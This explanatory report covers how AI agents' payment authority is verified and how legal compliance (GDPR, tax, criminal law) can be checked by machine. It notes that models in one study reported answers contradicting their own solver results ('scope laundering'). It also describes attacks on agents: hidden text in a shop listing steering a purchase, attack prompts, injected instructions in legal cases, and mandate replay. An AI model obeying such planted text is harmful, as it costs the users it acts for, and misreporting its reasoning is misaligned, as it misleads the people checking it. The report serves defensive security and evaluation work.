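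Suppose Ana runs a design studio and lets an agent spend up to 1,000 euros in total on office furniture before the end of October. The agent orders a desk for 600 euros. The payment service needs to answer four questions.

- Who is acting? It could be Ana's agent or a program that has copied the agent's credential.
- Who delegated the authority? Ana did, but she must be entitled to spend the studio's money.
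- What does the delegation cover? It covers a desk, but not a flight.
- Is this request permitted now? Ana may have withdrawn her permission, or the agent may have spent the money already.

*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) describes three roles that most identity systems have. The issuer signs a credential, the holder keeps and presents it, and the verifier decides whether to rely on it. Here, the company register could issue a credential stating that Ana is the studio's director, and the payment service would verify it. An agent adds a fourth role, the delegate, so Ana also signs a grant that contains the agent's public key, the purpose, the limit and the end date.

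### Seven checks in order

1. **Signature.** The payment service checks the register's signature on the credential and Ana's on the grant. If both are valid, nobody has changed either document since its author signed it.
2. **Proof of possession.** The service sends the agent a new random number, and the agent signs it with its private key. Somebody who has only copied the documents doesn't have this key, and a recording of an earlier answer would contain the wrong number.
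3. **Trusted issuer.** Anyone can create a key and sign a statement that Ana is a director. The service accepts this statement only from issuers on its own list.
4. **Expiry and revocation.** The expiry date is part of the signed document. Revocation happens after signing, so the service has to ask the issuer or consult a recent list of revoked credentials.
5. **Delegation chain.** The register confirms Ana's position, and Ana authorises the agent, which might pass part of the job to another agent. At each link, the service checks that the delegator was allowed to delegate and passed on no more authority than they had.
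6. **Scope.** The order must fit the last grant in the chain. A desk is office furniture, 600 euros is below the limit, and the end date hasn't passed.
7. **Local policy.** The service may have rules of its own, such as requiring Ana's confirmation for a first payment to a new shop.

The scope check depends on definitions outside the grant, so whoever decides what counts as "office furniture" can change what the agent may buy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, measured a similar effect in a dataspace, a network in which companies share data under contracts that software enforces. They made 90 edits to one agreement and evaluated each on 344,512 requests. Six of the edits only reclassified a data field, yet all six changed what the agreement authorised, and a program that looked for changes in the policy's text flagged none of them.

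If the service runs its checks only when the agent logs in at 9:00, and Ana revokes the grant at 9:30, the agent can still make a purchase at 10:00. Lee and Lee propose evaluating the policy at every action instead. Revocation then takes effect from the next action, provided that the service checks each time whether the grant has been revoked.

Saavedra Martinez writes the whole check as a function:

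Verify(C, π, Δ, P, S) → {true, false}

C is the set of credentials, π the proof that the agent controls its keys, Δ the chain of grants, P the verifier's policy and S recent information about revocation. None of these inputs, as defined, records how much the agent has already spent, so the function cannot enforce Ana's limit on total spending.

### Two purchases of 600 euros

Suppose the service does keep a record of spending, and the agent orders a desk and a meeting table at the same moment, each for 600 euros.

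| Step | Desk order | Table order | Recorded spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | service reads "0 spent" | – | 0 |
| 2 | – | service reads "0 spent" | 0 |
| 3 | 0 + 600 ≤ 1,000, so it passes | 0 + 600 ≤ 1,000, so it passes | 0 |
| 4 | service pays 600 | – | 600 |
| 5 | – | service pays 600 | 1,200 |

Each order passes all seven checks, but together they exceed the limit by 200 euros. Handling requests strictly one at a time, as Ferrando's theorem requires, would prevent this. It is faster to run most checks in parallel and have the service reserve the money for one request at a time.

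Let L be the limit, s the amount spent and r the amount reserved for payments in progress. For a purchase of a euros, the service tests whether

s + r + a ≤ L

and, if so, adds a to r. The test and the addition must be atomic, which means that no other request can come between them. If the desk order arrives first, 0 + 0 + 600 is within the limit, and r becomes 600. For the table, the service calculates 0 + 600 + 600 = 1,200 and refuses. When the payment for the desk succeeds, the service moves 600 from r to s, and if the shop cancels the order, it subtracts 600 from r. No step can raise s + r above L, so the agent can't overspend, however many orders it sends at once.

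This argument assumes that the agent uses each reservation only once. If the network fails just after the agent pays for the desk, the agent may send the same payment again, and 1,200 euros would leave the account when only 600 were reserved. The service therefore issues a single-use authorisation with a unique number for that exact purchase. The payment system checks that the number is unused and marks it as used, again in one atomic step.

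Every payment under the grant must also go through the same ledger. If two shops used payment services with separate ledgers, neither service would count what the agent had spent through the other. The grant can't carry a running total because its content is fixed once Ana signs it.

### The Authority Protocol

*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) combines these measures in the Authority Protocol, a design for company payments that applies to people as well as agents. All five authors are executives of ChainIT, the company behind the protocol.

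The protocol starts from a versioned authority record, which sets out who may act for a company, for what purpose and within what limits. In the paper's example, a company's record lets its finance director, Jane, approve payments of up to $100,000, but those above $25,000 need a second approver. Jane lets a purchasing agent pay approved cloud-services vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. If she later lowers these limits, the system adds a new entry and keeps the old one. An auditor can then see what the agent was allowed to do on any past date, but the old entry doesn't prove that the agent still has that authority.

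Before each payment, the system therefore needs fresh evidence that nobody has revoked the authority. It may use a stored, signed status report only if

current time − time of report ≤ min(limit for the risk level, limit in the authority policy)

For instance, if the two limits were ten minutes and five minutes, a report from seven minutes ago would be too old. A payment to a new payee counts as high-risk and needs a live query. Other facts, such as the result of a sanctions check, have their own age limits. A stored report can still miss a very recent revocation, which Blackburn and colleagues list among the remaining risks.

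A routine invoice for $3,800 goes through five steps.

1. The agent proposes the payment. It has no access to the company's bank credentials.
2. The system calculates a digest, a hash of the payer, payee, destination account, amount and other details, and checks the proposal against the rules.
3. A ledger reserves $3,800 of the agent's monthly allowance.
4. The system issues an execution credential, which is valid for one use within seconds or minutes and only for this digest and this reservation.
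5. An adapter in front of the payment system recalculates the digest from the actual instruction. If it matches, the adapter marks the credential as used and submits the payment.

Later, two proposals for $4,000 arrive together when only $5,000 of the monthly allowance remains. Each is within the single-payment limit, but the ledger can reserve money for only one. If the connection fails after the adapter has submitted a payment, the adapter must find out what happened to that payment before it submits anything again.

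Ten conditions must hold when the money moves. One concerns the identity of whoever is acting, and another their authority under the record. The other eight, such as fresh status, reserved money and an unused credential, concern whether this payment may go ahead now. A valid credential for the agent would therefore satisfy only a small part of what is required.

The digest also protects approvals by people. If a fraudster changes a supplier's account number after Jane has approved a payment, the digest changes and her approval no longer applies. But Jane can't read a digest, so she has to trust a screen to show her the details behind it. The screen is therefore part of the trusted base, because if it shows the wrong account number, she will approve a payment to an account she never saw.

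The paper describes how the parts should fit together, but it contains no measurements, tests or security proof to show how well they work. Existing payment systems do not generally accept the protocol's credentials, and each would need its own adapter.

### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced on 16 September 2025 according to its website, records a user's authorisation in signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the shop that the user authorised the purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the same to the companies that process the payment (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, *Beyond the Mandate*, 2026).

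AP2 has two modes. If Ana is present, she sees the final basket and approves both mandates. If she isn't, she signs "open" mandates in advance. These contain her constraints and the agent's public key. The agent later fills in the details of a particular purchase and signs "closed" mandates with its own key. According to AP2's specification, verifiers receive closed mandates in both modes.

When the agent orders the desk, the shop signs the basket, and the hash of the signed basket goes into both closed mandates. If somebody attaches the Payment Mandate to a different basket, the hashes won't match. When Ana isn't present, the verifiers also check that the agent's key is the one in her open mandates and that the purchase meets her constraints.

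The shared hash prevents substitution, but it doesn't stop somebody from submitting the same mandate twice. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, found that the first version of AP2 did not require verifiers to reject a mandate that had already been used. Nor did it strictly tie a mandate to the right shop when several shops shared a payment processor. Lan and colleagues, who work at eBay, proposed two additions:

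- The signed mandate contains a hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the scope. The verifier recalculates this hash from the incoming request, so a mandate for one shop fails at another.
- The mandate contains a unique number, which the verifier records at first use in an atomic step. The verifier can delete the number once the mandate has expired, because it would then reject the mandate anyway. The list therefore doesn't grow with every payment ever made.

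In a simulation with a mock shop, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none of the attacks, while the new verifier stopped them all and rejected no valid requests. Lan and colleagues designed the new verifier against these same attacks, so the result mainly shows that the program works as intended. The more informative result is the delay, which averaged about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

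Their algorithm rejects any repeat submission, even from an honest agent that lost its connection before receiving confirmation of a payment. The Authority Protocol instead returns the result of the first attempt, so the agent can check whether the payment went through without paying twice.

Rejecting replays wouldn't enforce Ana's limit either. The desk and the table need separate closed mandates with different numbers, so neither order is a replay. Aviv and colleagues add a further requirement that an open mandate may support several purchases only while all its cumulative limits hold. To meet it, verifiers need a shared record of spending, such as the ledger described above.

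AP2 has changed since Lan and colleagues examined it. Aviv and colleagues report that version 0.2, released in April 2026, added defences against replay. Google announced that this version also supports payments without the user present. Google also said it was donating the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that sets authentication standards. The FIDO Alliance (2026) then announced plans to develop specifications for purchases by agents, drawing on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

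### Can an agent prove compliance without revealing private data?

A payment service has to read a grant to check its scope, so it learns Ana's limit. A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this, because it convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes using such proofs to show that a particular request satisfies a policy.

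The agent discloses its identifier, a hash of the request, a hash of the context (such as the current level of risk), the policy's version, a unique number and the time. It keeps its secret key, its private attributes and the full request to itself. The proof establishes four things together:

BindPrincipal ∧ BindRequest ∧ BindContext ∧ SatisfyPolicy

The check confirms that the secret key belongs to the stated identifier, the private request and context match their hashes, and the policy allows this request in this context. Each part prevents a particular misuse. Without BindRequest, for example, an agent could get a proof for buying a desk and use it to buy something else.

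Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype that covers the agent's key, a hash of its plan and a fixed policy, but not the context. Over 20 runs on a desktop computer, preparing the data took an average of 62 milliseconds, creating the proof took 352 and verifying it took 309. The proof was 805 bytes. These times include starting the software for each step, so a permanently running service should be faster. But the policy was very small, with only 531 arithmetic constraints in the whole program, and creating a proof takes longer as the policy grows.

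A delay of about 0.7 seconds may not matter for a furniture order, but it would add up if an agent needed a proof for every tool call. The agent could instead create one proof for a whole plan, but the proof doesn't show whether the agent kept to the plan, which would then matter more. The Authority Protocol's adapter addresses a similar gap by comparing the approved digest with the actual payment instruction.

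The proof also doesn't replace the ledger. In the prototype, a gateway outside the proof stores the numbers already used. If Ana's agent requested both purchases at once, it could produce a valid proof for each, because neither proof would cover the other purchase. The proof applies only to the policy as encoded. If Agent-C's gift-card rule were encoded this way, an agent could produce a valid proof for a refund to an invented card.

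### What does a signed benchmark score show?

Some credentials describe an agent's abilities instead of its authority. In the AgentDID system (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each agent has an identifier registered on a blockchain, and issuers test agents and sign the results. An example credential records an agent's score of 0.785 out of 1 on AgentBench, a set of tasks for agents, including 0.75 on the part that involves using an online shop. It also contains the benchmark's version and a link to the full report.

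A valid signature shows that the issuer vouches for this score. It is much weaker evidence of how the agent will behave later, because the developer may have changed the model, the instructions or the tools since the test. A score of 0.785 across many tasks also doesn't mean the agent has a 78.5 per cent chance of completing Ana's order. The score is most useful for choosing between agents when the test was recent, the agent hasn't changed and the new task resembles the old ones.

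Credentials are static, so Xu and colleagues add a test at the time of interaction. For example, the verifier sends the agent a new text and asks it to summarise the text, look up the date and calculate a hash with named tools before a deadline. A correct answer is good evidence that the agent is online and can get these results now. But the agent might have passed the work to another agent, and it might still do badly at the real task. The security proof for AgentDID doesn't rule this out, because it defines readiness as the behaviour the verifier can observe.

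Xu and colleagues' description of the system's identity check includes the signatures, the random number, the issuers, the holder and the expiry dates, but not revocation. An issuer that discovers an error in a score would need a way to withdraw the credential before it expires.

### Which proposals are in use?

Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test for their August 2026 paper, so they built their own. The other proposals are designs or prototypes.

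| Proposal | Stage | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AP2 | published specification, further standards in development | security tests on Aviv and colleagues' own test system |
| Lan and colleagues' verifier | prototype | simulation with a mock shop |
| Authority Protocol | published design | worked examples, no measurements |
| zero-knowledge authorisation | prototype of part of the model | timings for one small policy |
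| AgentDID | prototype | experiments on an Ethereum test network |
| Saavedra Martinez's delegation grants | conceptual design | formal description |

Card networks and banks already use signatures, spending limits and reservations, so the individual techniques are less speculative than they may appear in the table. But their combination with agents that choose their own purchases lacks evidence from everyday use.

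### What can still go wrong with a valid credential?

The issuer may be wrong. If Ana left the studio last week and the company register still lists her as the studio's director, her credential passes every check. A signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. The register's accuracy is an environment assumption, in the sense used for the airline's guard. Blackburn and colleagues list wrong or delayed data from official sources among the risks their protocol doesn't remove.

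An authorised purchase may also fail to serve the person who delegated it. AP2 protects mandates after somebody has signed them, but not the product listings, tool results and messages that led the agent to choose the purchase. Aviv and colleagues identified 48 threats to AP2, rated eight high-risk in at least one kind of deployment, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight on their test system.

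For example, a shop could hide text in a listing to persuade the agent that only the 600-euro desk meets Ana's needs, although the shop sells an equally good one for 350. The agent then signs valid mandates for the expensive desk, the ledger reserves the money, and Ana pays 250 euros too much. A limit of 400 euros per desk would block the order, but to set it Ana would need to know what a suitable desk costs. Asking her to approve the final basket might not help, because the basket wouldn't include the cheaper desk.

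## Can compliance with the law be checked by machine?

The shop that sells Ana a desk must obey data protection law, whatever her grant permits. Software can record some of the events this law covers, such as a customer agreeing to marketing and the shop sending an advertisement. A program can then check that the agreement came first, much as it would check an airline's policy. Other laws require a judgment about the facts, such as whether a seller was negligent, and somebody has to make that judgment before a program can apply the rule.

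### Four rules from the GDPR

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) describes C-Trace, a monitor for parts of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). C-Trace sits between an agent and its tools and records six types of event: user messages, agent messages, tool calls, tool results, consents and erasure requests. It labels each event with the categories of personal data it contains, such as an email address or a date of birth, and with the purposes it serves.

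The main example is an online shop's agent called Shopper. The shop declares three purposes and lists the data necessary for each.

| Purpose | Necessary data | Tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| support | email address, order number | look up a customer, issue a refund, notify a customer |
| sales | email address, order number | place an order |
| marketing | email address | send a marketing email |

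Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the events, C(e) the data categories of event e, and Π(e) its purposes. C-Trace has four rules:

- If eᵢ processes personal data for a purpose π, an earlier event must record consent to π, unless the shop has marked π as a "legitimate interest".
- Every purpose in Π(eᵢ) must be one that the shop has declared.
- If eᵢ is a tool call, every category in C(eᵢ) must be necessary for at least one purpose in Π(eᵢ).
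- After an erasure request for a person s, no event may disclose an identifier of s.

The rules correspond to the GDPR's principles of consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure. All four are safety properties.

A refund call with an email address and an order number passes. If the agent adds the customer's date of birth, the call breaks the third rule. C-Trace then blocks the call or, if the operator has allowed it to remove data, removes the extra data and checks the call again.

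### A customer who claims to have consented yesterday

After receiving a refund, a customer writes (event e₈) that they consented to marketing yesterday and want to sign up with their email address. The agent treats the claim of consent as true and calls send_marketing_email, which would be event e₉.

C-Trace labels the call with the category "email" and the purpose "marketing", then searches e₁ to e₈ for a marketing consent. It doesn't count e₈, because only the shop's opt-in form or consent register can create a consent event. It therefore blocks the call and records the rule, the event number, the data category and the decision in an audit log. In Agent-C, by contrast, the agent itself could record that a customer had confirmed an action.

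If the customer did consent yesterday, C-Trace has blocked a lawful email. To prevent this, the shop has to copy earlier consents from its register into the trace when a conversation begins. The check therefore relies on the environment assumption that the register is complete and its relevant entries reach the monitor.

### Results with perfect and imperfect labels

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents. Shopper and an airline agent came from OpenAI's published examples, a medical agent was modelled on MedAgentBench, and the researchers wrote the fourth, which opens bank accounts. Each agent was tested in 400 conversations in which the user tried to cause a violation. Half were generated variations on a few requests, and half opened with a published attack prompt. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini and had instructions to carry out every request, so any protection had to come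 from the monitor.

The table shows how often the agents committed the intended violation without a monitor.

| Violation | Shop | Airline | Medical | Bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| processing without consent | 100% | 68% | 50% | 100% |
| use for an undeclared purpose | 59% | 49% | 73% | 58% |
| unnecessary data | 90% | 89% | 85% | 42% |
| disclosure after an erasure request | 50% | 32% | 40% | 48% |

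With perfect labels, C-Trace blocked every violation and raised no false alarms in 400 harmless conversations. Presidio, a Microsoft program that recognises personal data in single messages, greatly reduced the use of unnecessary data. It stopped almost no consent violations because it has no record of earlier consents. A simple keyword filter raised no false alarms in the shop but blocked 98 per cent of the bank's ordinary conversations. The bank needs a date of birth to verify a customer's identity, though it is unnecessary for a refund.

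As with Agent-C's perfect conformance score, C-Trace's design guarantees its 0 per cent attack success rate as long as the data labels are right. When Kahani and colleagues deleted each label with a probability of 10 per cent, C-Trace missed up to 12 per cent of violations, depending on the agent and the rule. With half the labels deleted, it missed up to 60 per cent. When they added wrong labels at a rate of 10 per cent, it raised false alarms in up to 16 per cent of harmless conversations.

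Neither test changed the purpose labels, so the results don't show what happens if C-Trace mislabels marketing as support. A real classifier's errors would also be less random. For example, it might miss every address in a language it handles badly, and C-Trace would then miss the same violation each time.

### How did the researchers count violations?

Kahani and colleagues counted successful attacks using a separate decision procedure, called an oracle, for each kind of violation. Each oracle reads the shop's policy and the events that the monitor let through, but doesn't use the monitor's code. The oracle for consent attacks, for example, looks for a marketing call with no earlier consent to marketing. An oracle can therefore detect violations that the monitor let through because of a bug, but it relies on the same interpretation of the law as the monitor.

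As a further check, Kahani and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the text of the GDPR articles and asked it to judge 251 violations. It agreed with the oracle on 88 per cent of them, but on only 71 per cent of the consent violations. The researchers attribute the gap to real ambiguity about when a repurposed support channel needs consent.

They also wrote the rules in three languages: Python for the monitor, Rego for outside auditors, and a temporal logic that an existing program called MonPoly can check. In one comparison, the Python monitor and MonPoly found the same violations at the same events in all 400 traces. In a separate comparison, the Python and Rego versions agreed on all 720 traces. This is good evidence against a coding error in any one version, but all three could be based on the same misreading of the law.

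### Does the consent rule match Article 6?

Article 6 of the GDPR gives six lawful bases for processing personal data: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task and legitimate interests. The consent rule in Kahani and colleagues' paper includes only consent and legitimate interests.

Suppose a customer orders a kettle. The shop needs some of their data to fulfil the contract, so it doesn't need consent to use that data. The agent calls order_item, whose purpose is "sales". Under the printed rule, C-Trace blocks the order unless the customer has consented to "sales" or the shop has marked sales as a legitimate interest. Marking sales that way would let the order through, but the shop's records would then give the wrong legal basis. This matters because the GDPR lets people object to processing based on legitimate interests, but not to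 processing based on a contract.

The bank's basis is a legal obligation to verify its customers' identity, which the printed rule also omits. C-Trace raised no false alarms for the bank, so either the tested version must have exempted identity checks or the trace must have contained consents for them. A rule closer to the law would let the operator state a legal basis for each purpose and require a consent event only where that basis is consent. The monitor still wouldn't detect an operator's choice of the wrong basis.

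The rule also ignores withdrawal, although Article 7 allows people to withdraw consent at any time. If a customer opts in at e₃ and out at e₅, a marketing email at e₉ passes because there was an earlier consent. For the call at eᵢ, the rule should require

∃j < i ( consent(eⱼ, π) ∧ ¬∃k ( j < k < i ∧ withdrawal(eₖ, π) ) )

so that a consent counts only if no withdrawal has followed it.

The erasure rule is too strict in some cases. If the agent replies that it has deleted the account of alice@example.com, it breaks the rule, because the reply discloses an identifier after the erasure request. Article 17 also has exceptions, for example where a law requires a company to keep the data. Kahani and colleagues suggest adding such exceptions purpose by purpose.

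### Duties outside the conversation

A monitor that observes only conversations can't check every duty under the GDPR. Kahani and colleagues exclude three that fall on the organisation: assessing the impact of risky processing, reporting data breaches and keeping records of processing. If a thief copies a shop's database, the shop may have to notify the regulator within 72 hours, even though nothing unusual appears in any conversation.

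For erasure, the trace can show that the agent asked the database to delete a customer's data, but not whether a copy remains in a backup. It also can't show whether the shop's list of necessary data is justified. If the shop lists date of birth as necessary for support, C-Trace will let the agent collect it for every refund. An auditor would have to compare the list with what the support staff actually use.

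### Statutes as programs

C-Trace's rules mostly concern what happened and in what order. Many laws instead attach consequences to legal categories, such as citizenship, and for decades people have tried to write such laws as programs. Marek Sergot and colleagues published an early example, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, in 1986. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) mentions it alongside later work in Canada and the United States, and explains that many early legal programs used Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer searches for a way to prove an answer from them.

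One of the Act's rules can be simplified as follows. A person born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect in 1983 is a British citizen if a parent was a citizen or was settled there at the time:

born(x) ∧ (citizenParent(x) ∨ settledParent(x)) ⇒ citizen(x)

The facts of a case also have to become formulas. Maya was born in Leeds in 1990, and born(Maya) is easy to establish from her birth certificate. But whether her mother was "settled" is a legal question about her mother's immigration status, and the program needs the answer before it can apply the rule.

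Let R be the rule and F the facts. Maya's citizenship follows from them if R ∧ F ∧ ¬citizen(Maya) is unsatisfiable, meaning that there is no situation in which the rule and facts hold and she is not a citizen. A solver tests R ∧ F ∧ citizen(Maya) to find out whether it follows that she is not a citizen.

| What F says about Maya's parents | Could she be a non-citizen? | Could she be a citizen? | Conclusion |
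| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| her mother was a citizen | no | yes | she is a citizen |
| nothing | yes | yes | undetermined |
| neither was a citizen or settled | yes | yes | undetermined |

Even in the last case, it doesn't follow that Maya isn't a citizen. The rule describes one way of being a citizen, and the Act contains several others, such as registration. To conclude that she isn't a citizen, the program would need every route to citizenship and a statement that there are no more.

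Prolog would return "false" in both undetermined cases, because it treats whatever it can't prove as false. This is reasonable when a flight is missing from a complete timetable. But an official who took the answer literally might refuse Maya a passport because nobody had asked about her mother.

### The most accurate method was not faithful

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make this distinction in contracts. Each test item paired a clause from a real confidentiality agreement with a statement. The statement is "entailed" if the clause guarantees it, "contradicted" if the clause rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise.

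In one example, the clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed, and the statement is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. Wang and colleagues labelled this pair neutral because the statement doesn't follow unless the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, though a lawyer might accept it. They relabelled 400 pairs by this strict standard, and 89 changed from entailed or contradicted to neutral. Added variants brought the test set to 610 pairs.

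The researchers compared three main methods. In the direct method, the model read the text and chose a label. In model-based formal reasoning, the model translated the text into logic, and the researchers prompted it to run the solver and report the label. In the solver method, the researchers ran the solver themselves on the model's translation.

| Model | Direct answer | Model-based formal reasoning | Translation plus solver |
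| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Model-based formal reasoning was the best method for three of the five models and produced the highest accuracy, 83.0 per cent with Claude. Always answering "neutral" would score 48 per cent. But the models often reported a label that differed from the solver's result on the same formulas, which Wang and colleagues call "scope laundering". The rate ranged from 15.3 per cent of cases for GPT-OSS to 52.5 per cent for Qwen, or 28.6 per cent for Qwen if cases with invalid code are excluded.

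A model whose answer doesn't follow from its own formulas may still be right, because the formulas may contain a translation error. This helps explain how the method could outperform the solver. But in such cases, a lawyer who checks the formulas is checking an argument that the model didn't use.

Invalid code also lowered the solver's scores. DeepSeek's programs still failed after three repair attempts in 23.6 per cent of cases, while all of Claude's eventually ran. With Claude's translations, the solver wrongly labelled neutral statements as entailed in 3.9 per cent of all cases, compared with 20.3 per cent when Claude answered directly.

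### Wrong answers and withheld answers in tax

A wrong answer from a legal adviser can be worse than no answer, so Jurayj and colleagues counted wrong answers and withheld answers separately. They tested models on 100 invented tax cases based on nine sections of US tax law, using a version of the law that earlier researchers had edited to remove ambiguity. The models either calculated the tax directly or translated the law and the case into Prolog. If the Prolog program produced no answer within ten seconds, the system withheld one.

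| Model and method | Correct | Wrong | Withheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3, Prolog | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| GPT-5, direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5, Prolog | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5, both methods must agree | 46 | 6 | 48 |

Prolog reduced the number of wrong answers for every model tested, but only o3 also gave more correct answers. GPT-5's 13 wrong answers came from programs that ran without error but calculated the wrong amount, so the fact that a program runs is weak evidence that the translation is correct.

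Jurayj and colleagues also estimated what these errors would cost a company that accepted liability for them. They counted overpaid tax in full, added a 20 per cent penalty for large underpayments, and charged $270, the average cost of filing a US tax return, whenever the system withheld an answer. Using Prolog cut GPT-5's cost per case from $299 to $123. The advantage would shrink if withholding an answer cost more.

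### Criminal cases in L4L and LexGuard

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, describe L4L, a system for Chinese criminal law. Language models translate statutes and official interpretations into formulas in advance, and the developers test these on cases with known outcomes. Each rule has the form

article applies ∧ clause applies ⇒ conduct is prohibited ∧ penalty lies in a given range

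For a new case, one model extracts facts and proposes articles of law as a prosecutor would, and another does the same as a defence lawyer would. The solver discards articles and clauses that don't fit the facts. A third model then writes the judgment, using similar cases as background.

In the worked example, Gong Qiang sells MDMA for 1,000 yuan and later surrenders to the police. An official interpretation defines a "relatively large quantity" of MDMA as more than 20 but less than 100 grams. The extracted weight is 6 grams, so the solver rejects the harsher clauses and selects the one for small quantities, which carries a sentence of up to three years. The last model recommends about one year, which is close to the real sentence, but the solver establishes only the three-year limit.

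In the case summary, Gong handed over 10 grams, but both models listed 6. The difference doesn't matter here because both amounts are below 20 grams. If he had sold 24 grams and the models had extracted 6, the solver would have used the wrong amount to prove that the lighter clause applied.

The solver's test is also weaker than a proof of guilt. L4L keeps a clause if the facts and the clause can both be true. If the file didn't mention weapons and the formulas didn't settle the point, the solver could treat the defendant as armed and select a harsher clause. L4L limits this risk by giving each field a default value. But the default for age is 18 or over, so a 16-year-old whose age is missing from the file would count as an adult. A court that presumes innocence would need the facts to entail every element of the offence. Maya's citizenship passed that test only when her mother was known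 to be a citizen.

*Which Changes Matter?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes LexGuard, the same group's replacement for L4L. LexGuard groups similar offences and has the two models argue over which one fits. The table shows results on the same collection of Chinese cases. F1 accounts for both missed and wrongly added articles, and higher is better. General articles cover matters such as surrender and repeat offending.

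| System | Articles on offences: F1 | General articles: F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o alone | 70.0% | 18.0% |
| L4L (called L4M in its results) | 75.0% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 75.5% | 31.1% |
| LexGuard with GPT-5.2 | 79.0% | 39.1% |

On offences, GPT-5.2 alone did slightly better than L4L. The solver still seems to help LexGuard, the newer system, because its score on offences fell to 61.0 per cent without the solver. When the systems had to find the articles themselves, L4L's sentences were wrong by an average of 17.3 months and Claude 4 Sonnet's by 16.0 months, although the paper claims that L4L leads overall. L4L's average error was 12.1 months when it received the correct articles.

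Where a group of similar offences was relevant, such as theft and fraud, LexGuard selected exactly the right articles in 88.7 per cent of cases, compared with 58.6 per cent for GPT-5.2 alone. But misleading additions to the case, such as an irrelevant expert opinion or an instruction to reach a particular verdict, still succeeded 49.9 per cent of the time, compared with 56.3 per cent for GPT-5.2 alone. If such text changes the facts that the models extract, the solver can't correct for it.

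### An insurer's capital

Financial rules contain many numerical thresholds, which makes them easier to translate into formulas. Hsia, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Compliance*, used a language model to translate 87 penalty decisions by Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission, and the laws they cited. On manual review, the first version of the formulas was correct in 86.2 per cent of cases.

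In one case, an insurer's capital was 111.09 per cent of the amount at risk. A ratio from 50 to just under 150 per cent put it in level 3, where the insurer owed a penalty unless it had taken the required measures:

level3_done ⇔ plan_submitted ∧ plan_executed ∧ person_removed ∧ asset_approved

The insurer had submitted an improvement plan but not carried it out. Hsia and colleagues gave the solver the law, these facts and the statement that no penalty was due. The solver found that they couldn't all be true, whatever the values of the two variables the case didn't mention. This proves a violation under the formulas.

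The solver then looked for the fewest changes to the facts that would remove the penalty. It changed one, plan_executed, from "false" to "true". Hsia and colleagues conclude that the insurer could restore compliance by carrying out its plan. But the case facts didn't include values for person_removed and asset_approved. The system leaves such variables open, so the solver could set both to "true" without this counting as a change. Carrying out the plan might therefore not have been enough under these formulas.

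Counting changes can also produce impractical advice. Raising the insurer's capital from 111 to 200 per cent of the amount at risk would remove the penalty too, and it counts as one change.

The evaluation doesn't show whether the system would clear an innocent firm. All 87 cases were known violations, and whenever the solver found no violation, the model rewrote the formulas until the solver found one. The system scored 100 per cent at restoring compliance, compared with 33.3 per cent for a language model alone, but Hsia and colleagues used the solver's own output as the correct answer. The solver identified violations in 0.021 seconds, compared with 7.01 for the language model alone, but this leaves out the average of 37 seconds that the model needed to write the formulas.

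### Vague terms, exceptions and conflicts

In Gong's case, a court had already defined "relatively large quantity", so the program could use an official number. A shop has no such number for deciding which data are "necessary" for a refund, so any list is a choice, like the 50-record limit in the medical rules. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that LexGuard can't fully represent provisions that lawmakers left vague on purpose.

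Exceptions cause a different problem, because in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels a conclusion. Suppose a bank has two rules:

erasureRequested(s) ⇒ ¬disclose(s)

courtOrder(s) ⇒ disclose(s)

The two rules are consistent as long as no customer falls under both. If a court orders the bank to hand over the records of a customer who has requested erasure, the rules require the bank both to disclose the records and to withhold them. The solver can detect the conflict but not resolve it. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so a program that didn't check for the contradiction could prove anything about this customer.

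The bank could rewrite the first rule as

erasureRequested(s) ∧ ¬courtOrder(s) ⇒ ¬disclose(s)

The GDPR's exceptions, not logic, justify this change. To apply the rewritten rule, the bank must also know that there is no court order. If the file doesn't mention one, the solver can't conclude that disclosure is forbidden. The programmer has to decide whether to assume that no exception applies until somebody shows that one does. Lawyers call this the burden of proof, and who bears it varies between areas of law.

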